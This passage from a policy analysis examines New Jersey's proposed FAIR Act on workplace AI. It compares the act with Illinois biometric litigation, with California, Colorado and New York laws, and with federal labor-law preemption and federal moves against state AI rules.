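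Facebook paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit over its use of face recognition to suggest names for people in photos. More than a million Illinois users received about $400 each, and their lawyers received $97.5 million. In the first case to reach a jury, 45,600 truck drivers sued the railroad BNSF because the gates at its yards scanned their fingerprints. The jury found a violation for each driver, and the judge awarded $5,000 apiece, a total of $228 million. The judge later threw out that award, and BNSF settled for $75 million, or about $1,600 per driver before fees.

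The law's most serious defect emerged in a suit against the restaurant chain White Castle, whose employees scanned their fingers to use company computers. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held, 4–3, that every scan was a separate violation. An employee who scans four times a day for 250 days a year would accumulate 1,000 violations, worth at least $1 million. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to 9,500 people. The court noted that judges could award less and asked the legislature to clarify the law.

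White Castle settled in 2024 for $9.4 million, slightly less than $1,000 per employee. That August, Illinois amended the law so that repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as one violation. Under the new rule, White Castle's 9,500 employees could have claimed between $9.5 million and $47.5 million. People can still sue without proving an injury.

Without private lawsuits, a law can go unenforced for years, as happened in Texas. The state passed a biometric privacy law in 2009 that only the attorney general can enforce, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The attorney general first sued under it in 2022, against Facebook's parent company, Meta. Private lawyers in Illinois had sued Facebook over the same feature in 2015. Meta agreed in 2024 to pay $1.4 billion in the Texas case, more than twice what the Illinois users won, but the money went to the state.

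This history supports both letting workers sue and the business groups' complaint about penalties unrelated to harm. The FAIR Act avoids the worst of the problem because its fines for a first violation appear to apply per person rather than per scan. But the phrase "first violation" implies higher fines for later ones. If the company in the example scores its packers every Monday without notice, a lawyer could argue that the second Monday is a second violation. The bill should define a continuing practice as one violation until a court or the labor department tells the employer to stop.

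### Vendor liability

Section 20 would make vendors and employers jointly liable, which would stop each from blaming the other and spare workers the main dispute in *Mobley v. Workday*. BNSF lost after telling the jury that a contractor ran its fingerprint scanners, but a worker with less money behind the case might have given up.

The economic argument for vendor liability is that a vendor can fix a fault once for all its customers. If a pace score leaves out hours spent training new staff, the vendor could correct it in 500 warehouses with a few lines of code, while any one warehouse might never discover the error. An employer can do little about a product's design except refuse to buy the product.

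That reasoning applies only to faults the vendor can control. In the example, the company failed to mail letters notifying its packers, and changing the software wouldn't have prevented that. Making the vendor pay would protect the packers if the company went bankrupt but wouldn't improve the product. The same is true if a vendor ships its software with break-time tracking switched off and a manager turns it on. A better rule would hold vendors responsible for design, default settings and false claims about what a product does, and excuse them when a customer ignores clear instructions.

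Vendor liability would be especially hard to apply to general-purpose chatbots. If a manager pastes sales records into one and asks whom to dismiss, its maker may count as a vendor without knowing about this use. Makers would probably respond by forbidding such use in their terms of service, which managers are unlikely to read.

Contracts could also shift the cost. A large retailer could demand that a small software company reimburse it for any judgment, while a dominant payroll company could demand the same from a shop with 30 employees. Section 17 protects workers' rights but probably doesn't prevent businesses from dividing the cost between themselves. The business with less bargaining power would then have the incentive to fix the software.

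There is little direct evidence about vendors of workplace AI, but Illinois offers some clues. Sony refused to sell its Aibo robot dog there because the dog recognizes faces. In 2018 Google blocked users in Illinois from a feature that matched selfies with paintings. It also blocked users in Texas, where only the state can sue. The payroll company ADP and the time-clock maker Kronos, which depend on employers, stayed in Illinois after settling cases over their fingerprint time clocks. ADP settled for $25 million in 2021 and Kronos for $15.3 million in 2022. Leaving New Jersey would be harder for a payroll company than for a toy maker, because the payroll company would lose national customers with workers there.

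Studies of other industries suggest that liability's effect on innovation depends on its size. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) found that manufacturers facing low or moderate liability costs invested more in new products, apparently to make them safer, while very high costs discouraged innovation. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) examined a case in which liability had a chilling effect. After jaw implants failed around 1990, patients sued both the implant makers and the companies that had supplied the raw materials. Some large suppliers stopped selling to makers of permanent implants, since these sales had earned them little compared with the possible damages. New patents for implants fell by roughly a third relative to other medical devices.

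An AI company that sells a general model to hundreds of small hiring startups is in much the same position as those suppliers. It might earn a few thousand dollars from a startup whose customers could face $1.2 million in fines, so it could sensibly refuse the business. Vendor liability would probably do some good when applied to large vendors that sell directly to employers, because they have more to lose by leaving and are better able to fix their products. Small vendors and general-purpose suppliers are the most likely to leave. A cap tied to what a vendor earns from the product in New Jersey would reduce that risk, provided the employer remained liable for the rest.

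## Laws in other states and the limits set by federal law

As of December 2026, no state has enacted workplace AI rules as broad as those in the FAIR Act, though California, Colorado and Illinois have each enacted some of those rules. California and Colorado started with more ambitious versions and cut them back, which is useful evidence about which parts of the New Jersey bill could become law. Federal law can displace conflicting rules in any of these states.

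### What other states require

The table compares the FAIR Act as introduced with three enacted laws and a New York bill that has passed both houses.

| Law | Coverage | Assessment | Notice | Human review | Private suits | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey FAIR Act | Monitoring, quotas and decisions from hiring to dismissal | Independent, before use | 60 days before use, to workers and their union | Before the decision, plus an appeal | Yes | Approved by a Senate committee |
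| California SB 947 | Mainly discipline and dismissal | None | With the decision | Before a decision that relies mainly on software | None in the act itself | Applies from July 1, 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Major decisions, including hiring, pay and dismissal | None | Before use and after a harmful decision | On request, after a harmful decision | No | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois HB 3773 | Discrimination in decisions from recruitment to dismissal | None | That the employer uses AI | None | Yes, after a complaint to the state | In force |
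| New York AI Labor Information Act | Employers with more than 50 workers, and public companies | None, but a yearly report to the state | None to workers | None | No | Apparently awaiting the governor |

Illinois added its rules to an existing civil rights statute, the Human Rights Act, and they took effect on January 1, 2026, according to AI Law Tracker, a website that follows state legislation. Employers may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect or use zip codes as a stand-in for race or another protected trait. The zip code rule is much narrower than the FAIR Act's clause on traits unrelated to job performance, but an employer can tell at once whether it applies. Workers can sue because the Human Rights Act already let them. New Jersey legislators could let workers sue under section 2(j) by moving it into the Law Against Discrimination.

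Colorado's experience is discouraging for supporters of independent assessments. Its 2024 AI Act would have required employers to run a risk management program and assess the impact of their systems. On May 14, 2026, before the act took effect and its assessments could be tested, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that dropped both requirements and a general duty of care, according to the National Law Review.

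Colorado's replacement law still requires employers to tell workers and applicants before using a covered tool. Anyone harmed by a decision can correct wrong data and ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration," according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 must first give a company 60 days to fix a violation. Employers must also keep records for at least three years, according to Argento, Gordon and Wang, lawyers at Littler.

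Two provisions of Colorado's AI law would be useful in New Jersey. The law excludes tools that only summarize, organize or draft material for a person, unless they also produce a score or recommendation that materially influences the outcome (Venable, *Colorado's New AI Law*, 2026). A similar exclusion in the FAIR Act would make clear that the act does not cover a chatbot that only helps a manager word a performance review. Colorado also divides liability between employers and developers according to fault, and voids contract terms that would make one pay for the other's discrimination. In New Jersey, such a rule would stop large employers from shifting that cost to small vendors.

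New York's AI Labor Information Act would collect information without imposing restrictions on companies' use of AI. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026) would require covered companies to estimate each year how many employees they had displaced, hired or decided not to replace because of AI. The state would publish totals by industry, region and company size. A company that never filed could be fined up to $500 a day, or about $182,500 a year, but the state would waive or reduce the fine if the company filed within 90 days of a warning. The act is more like Zwicker's bill on reporting AI job cuts than the FAIR Act.

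Governor Kathy Hochul does not appear to have decided whether to sign New York's AI Labor Information Act. Its sponsors were still urging her to sign it on August 27, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). She has until the end of the year, according to the National Law Review. In late November she signed 40 other bills and vetoed 21, according to Clark's *Full list* (2026). She vetoed another AI bill, which would have made chatbots warn users about errors, and called its approach "inflexible" and "one-size-fits-all," according to Campbell's *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026).

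The Massachusetts FAIR Act is still pending. Chrissy Lynch, president of the Massachusetts union federation, responded to California's new laws by saying it was time for Massachusetts to act (California Federation of Labor Unions, 2026). But the Massachusetts Legislature's formal sessions ended on July 31 and its two-year term ends in early January, so legislators will probably have to introduce the bill again.

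### California's veto and second attempt

Senator Jerry McNerney introduced the first No Robo Bosses Act, SB 7, in March 2025. The original bill would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to hire, promote, discipline or dismiss people, and from using workers' personal information in predictive models, according to StateScoop's *California ‘No Robo Bosses Act’ would bar AI from making personnel decisions*. The legislature amended it over the summer and passed it in September.

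Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7 on October 13, 2025. According to the trade publication HR Dive, he complained that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools," while failing to address misuse directly. He also found its restrictions too broad. He thought upcoming privacy regulations "partially covered" the subject, but the law firm Mintz noted in *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025) that he did not say which parts.

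McNerney introduced a new version, SB 947, in 2026, which dropped the advance notice requirement. Employers would have to notify a worker only after using a system to help decide on discipline or discharge, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips (2026). The bill also added a ban on software meant to predict employees' behavior.

Legislators then cut the bill further, as the successive drafts on CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) page show. They removed workers' right to sue and replaced a right to a copy of 12 months of data with a right to a description of it. They also changed "worker" to "employee" and removed most references to "deactivation," which is when an app company closes a driver's account. The law probably leaves out most app-based drivers in California, because a 2020 ballot measure treats them as contractors. Legislators also narrowed the ban on prediction, which now covers only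 predicting that workers will exercise their legal rights and punishing them for it.

The Assembly passed the bill 53 to 14, and the Senate agreed 28 to 10. The cuts evidently persuaded Newsom, who signed it on September 30, 2026. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill to the end because of its costs and penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

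The enacted text of California's SB 947, on GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) page, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system for discipline or dismissal. Its human check on decisions that rely "primarily" on such a system is weaker than it sounds, because the reviewer may corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. A California supervisor reviewing the picker's score of 68 items an hour, which ignored the time she spent training new staff, could divide the items in her scanner log by her paid hours, get 68 again and count the score as corroborated. The picker could ask for a description of her data and would have the name of someone to contact, but she would have no right to appeal.

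The California law seems stronger than the FAIR Act on the burden of proof. Once the state shows that an employer used an automated system in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Workers and agencies can rarely see how a manager reached a decision, so a similar rule in New Jersey would make the word "determinatively" in section 9 much easier to apply.

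The penalty under California's SB 947 is only $500 per violation, but public prosecutors as well as the labor commissioner can enforce the law, and they can seek punitive damages in court. Workers may also be able to sue indirectly, because SB 947 is part of the Labor Code and California's Private Attorneys General Act lets employees collect some Labor Code penalties on the state's behalf. Employers will no doubt argue that the legislature chose to exclude such suits when it deleted the right to sue from the bill.

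Newsom signed several companion laws. SB 951 requires employers to say in mass layoff notices when AI caused the job losses. AB 1331 generally bans surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms, and AB 1883 restricts AI surveillance that infers emotions or collects data from the nervous system. Connecticut has required AI information in layoff notices since October 1, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. A broader California bill that would have required employers to disclose their use of AI at work died in an Assembly committee, as reported in Tech Times UK's *California Targets AI Bosses With New Laws on Firings, Bathroom Snooping* (2026).

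### Which provisions survive

California and Colorado both kept the duties that arise when someone is about to lose a job or has just lost one, but dropped or weakened those that apply to every tool in advance. Neither law includes an independent assessment or an express right for workers to sue. If New Jersey follows the same pattern, the FAIR Act's human review and its right to see one's data have a good chance of surviving, while sections 3 and 19 look most likely to be dropped or weakened. The bans on tracking people at home or off duty should also survive because, like California's bathroom ban, they can be explained in a sentence and cost most employers nothing.

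Colorado and California still require advance notice. Colorado accepts a prominent public notice from employers. California's privacy regulations, which apply to automated decisions from January 1, 2027, require a more detailed one, as Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy association IAPP explains in *A view from DC* (2026). They also require businesses to offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can reverse the decision, with exceptions for some hiring tools. So Newsom was partly right that other rules covered the subject. But the regulations apply only when software makes a decision without real human involvement, and they exempt companies that have less than about $28 million in annual revenue and don't handle large amounts of personal data.

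New Jersey could use a similar threshold for its assessments, which would address much of the concern about shops with 30 employees. Neither state has a close equivalent to the 60-day wait, so their experience offers little evidence about its chances.

Two states are also a small sample. Newsom and Polis are both Democrats who worried about burdening technology companies, and Governor Sherrill may weigh that concern differently. She could also use a conditional veto, an option Newsom lacked, to remove the private suits from the bill within a few weeks if legislators agreed, whereas McNerney had to start over the next year.

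### The patchwork objection

Business groups object that state AI laws conflict, that each new one raises costs, and that a single federal rule would be better.

State laws on workplace AI differ. If a manager makes a real decision after looking at a software ranking, California's privacy rules on automated decisions do not apply, but Colorado's law does if the ranking had more than a trivial effect. An employer that follows Colorado's rules in both states still complies with both laws. Laws truly conflict only when one state requires what another forbids, which seems to be rare. The closest example involves record keeping. Colorado requires employers to keep records of covered decisions for at least three years, while the Michigan bill would let them keep monitoring data for at most three years. An employer that used one log of workers' pace for both purposes would have to keep it for exactly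 three years.

The argument about cost is stronger. Suppose a retailer spends $50,000 to build a system for reviewing and explaining dismissals, and $20,000 on lawyers and adjustments for each state. Covering five states would cost $150,000, which is far less than building five separate systems but $80,000 more than complying with one rule. The extra cost would fall on companies that operate in several states, which most small firms do not do.

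Few real figures exist on the cost of compliance. Crenshaw (2026) complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, that Colorado had published no quantitative analysis of what complying with its draft rules would cost. Crenshaw also asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. Both the complaint and the request are reasonable, and the FAIR Act's 18-month delay would allow those twelve months if New Jersey's labor department published its rules in the first six.

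States can reduce duplication themselves. Under SB 947, an employer that gives the required notice does not have to give a substantially similar one under most other California laws. New Jersey could likewise accept an assessment or notice prepared for another state if it contained the same information.

Whether a federal rule would be better depends on its terms. Congress could set a minimum and let states go further, as it does with wages. The federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, New Jersey's is more than twice that, and national retailers cope with the difference. A federal maximum would give companies the uniformity they want, but it could also make a mistake hard to correct. Much of what is known about hiring audits comes from New York City, which decided to try them, and legislators elsewhere can now avoid the city's errors.

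Supporters of state laws reply that there is no federal rule to wait for. Newsom made this argument when he signed the California bills, saying "We have to do a lot more in the absence of federal leadership," according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). This is a good reply to anyone who wants states to wait for Congress, but it doesn't address the objection of a company that supports a strong federal law and doesn't want fifty state laws as well. However, Congress has not passed such a law. The federal No Robot Bosses Act, for example, is still only a bill.

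### Union activity and federal labor law

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private employees the right to organize and bargain collectively. The Supreme Court has read it as limiting state law through two doctrines, each named after a case.

In *San Diego Building Trades Council v. Garmon* (1959), the Supreme Court reversed a state court's award of $1,000 to the owners of a California lumber business that unions had picketed. It held that states may not regulate conduct that the National Labor Relations Act even arguably protects or prohibits, because Congress gave those questions to the National Labor Relations Board. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Court held that states can't add their own penalties either, and struck down a Wisconsin law that barred repeat violators of the act from state contracts.

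The FAIR Act bans the use of monitoring tools to interfere with union activity. The National Labor Relations Act already forbids most such monitoring, so a state fine would be an extra penalty of the kind the Supreme Court rejected in *Gould*. New Jersey could probably enforce the ban only for workers the federal act doesn't cover.

Courts have not relaxed the rule when the federal board cannot decide cases. The board had too few members to do so for most of 2025, so New York and California passed laws letting state agencies handle some private-sector disputes. Federal judges blocked both laws that year.

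Section 2(j)'s union clause is open to the same challenge. Legislators could avoid much of the risk by deleting it and relying on the clause about traits unrelated to job performance, which would also prohibit a "union risk" score. In *Sears v. San Diego County District Council of Carpenters* (1978), the Supreme Court let a state court apply ordinary trespass law to union picketers because whether they were trespassing was a different question from any the National Labor Relations Board would decide. New Jersey could defend a general privacy rule on similar grounds.

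The other doctrine comes from *Machinists v. Wisconsin Employment Relations Commission* (1976). During contract talks, union members refused to work overtime, and the state commission ordered them to stop. Although federal law neither protected nor prohibited the refusal, the Court ruled against Wisconsin because Congress had meant to leave such tactics to the "free play of economic forces." States therefore can't help one side in a labor dispute by restricting the other's peaceful economic pressure.

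An employer could use *Machinists* to challenge the rule that unions must receive 60 days' notice of new software. It would argue that federal law already determines when a company must inform and bargain with a union, and that New Jersey is giving unions an advantage Congress chose not to give them. The state's reply seems stronger to me. The rule would not require a private employer to bargain or accept any terms, nonunion workers would get the same notice, and New Jersey's mass layoff law already requires employers to notify unions. If a court disagreed, it could strike down only the requirement to notify unions, and any worker could still give their own notice to a shop steward.

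Most of the bill is less vulnerable to challenge under federal law because states may set minimum labor standards for union and nonunion workers alike. The Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts requirement that health plans cover mental illness in *Metropolitan Life v. Massachusetts* (1985), and a Maine law on severance pay in *Fort Halifax Packing v. Coyne* (1987). In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld a New York City law that bars fast-food chains from dismissing workers without good cause. That law restricts employers at least as much as section 9 would. The bill's limits on off-duty tracking, required human review and right to appeal all look like minimum labor standards.

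As a further safeguard, California's SB 947 lets a union waive the law in a contract that provides its own protection from algorithmic management. The FAIR Act bans waivers, and Gelman's summary of it includes no such exception. Adding one would let a union trade the 60-day wait for something its members value more.

The Occupational Safety and Health Act could limit the rule on dangerous quotas in section 2(h). Under that act, a state without an approved plan for private workplaces can't regulate a safety issue that a federal standard already covers, and New Jersey's plan covers only public employees. Congress repealed the federal ergonomics standard in 2001 and the government has not replaced it, so no such standard currently displaces the rule. A future federal standard on the pace of work could do so.

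### Federal action against state AI laws

President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, that aims to replace state AI laws with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge those laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considers onerous. States with such laws could lose part of their federal broadband money. New Jersey's allocation is about $264 million, but only what remains after the state pays to build networks would be at risk.

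An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court to find that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. One argument named in the order is that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. That would be hard to prove against the FAIR Act, which governs how employers treat people who work in New Jersey. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. In 2024, a federal appeals court rejected a similar challenge to New Jersey's protections for temporary workers.

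Employers or vendors might also argue that the bill's notice and public registry requirements compel them to speak. Hochul cited free-speech concerns when she vetoed the chatbot warnings, which would have applied even to fiction and other expressive work. Courts are usually more tolerant of rules that require a business to disclose plain facts about its own conduct, such as which software it uses to discipline workers.

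In the best-known lawsuit so far, Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 over Colorado's 2024 law, and enforcement was still on hold in October, according to Mills. Colorado has since replaced the law, so the case may never produce a ruling that helps New Jersey. The threat of a suit can still make legislators cautious, especially in a state that would have to pay for its own defense.

In July 2026 the Trump administration put forward a proposal against state AI laws it regards as ideological. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the proposal singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination," even though the state had already repealed that law. The FAIR Act's section 2(j) would be an obvious next target. Repealing or blocking section 2(j) would not free employers to use biased software, because New Jersey's older discrimination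 law would still apply.

Congress, unlike the president, could override state AI laws directly, but it has been reluctant so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to attach a similar measure to the annual defense bill failed that December. Congress still had not passed a comprehensive AI law when Newsom signed the California bills at the end of September 2026. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

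The effect on New Jersey would depend on the wording of the federal law. The 2025 executive order called for a law that would not override state rules on the states' own purchase and use of AI, so the FAIR Act's rules for public agencies might survive even if Congress overrode the rest. The act's limits on GPS trackers and other simple monitoring tools might also survive, because many of these tools involve no AI. The rules on decision software at private companies would be the most likely to be overridden. The act would not take effect until mid-2028 at the earliest, so Congress would have well over a year to override those rules before any employer had to follow them.
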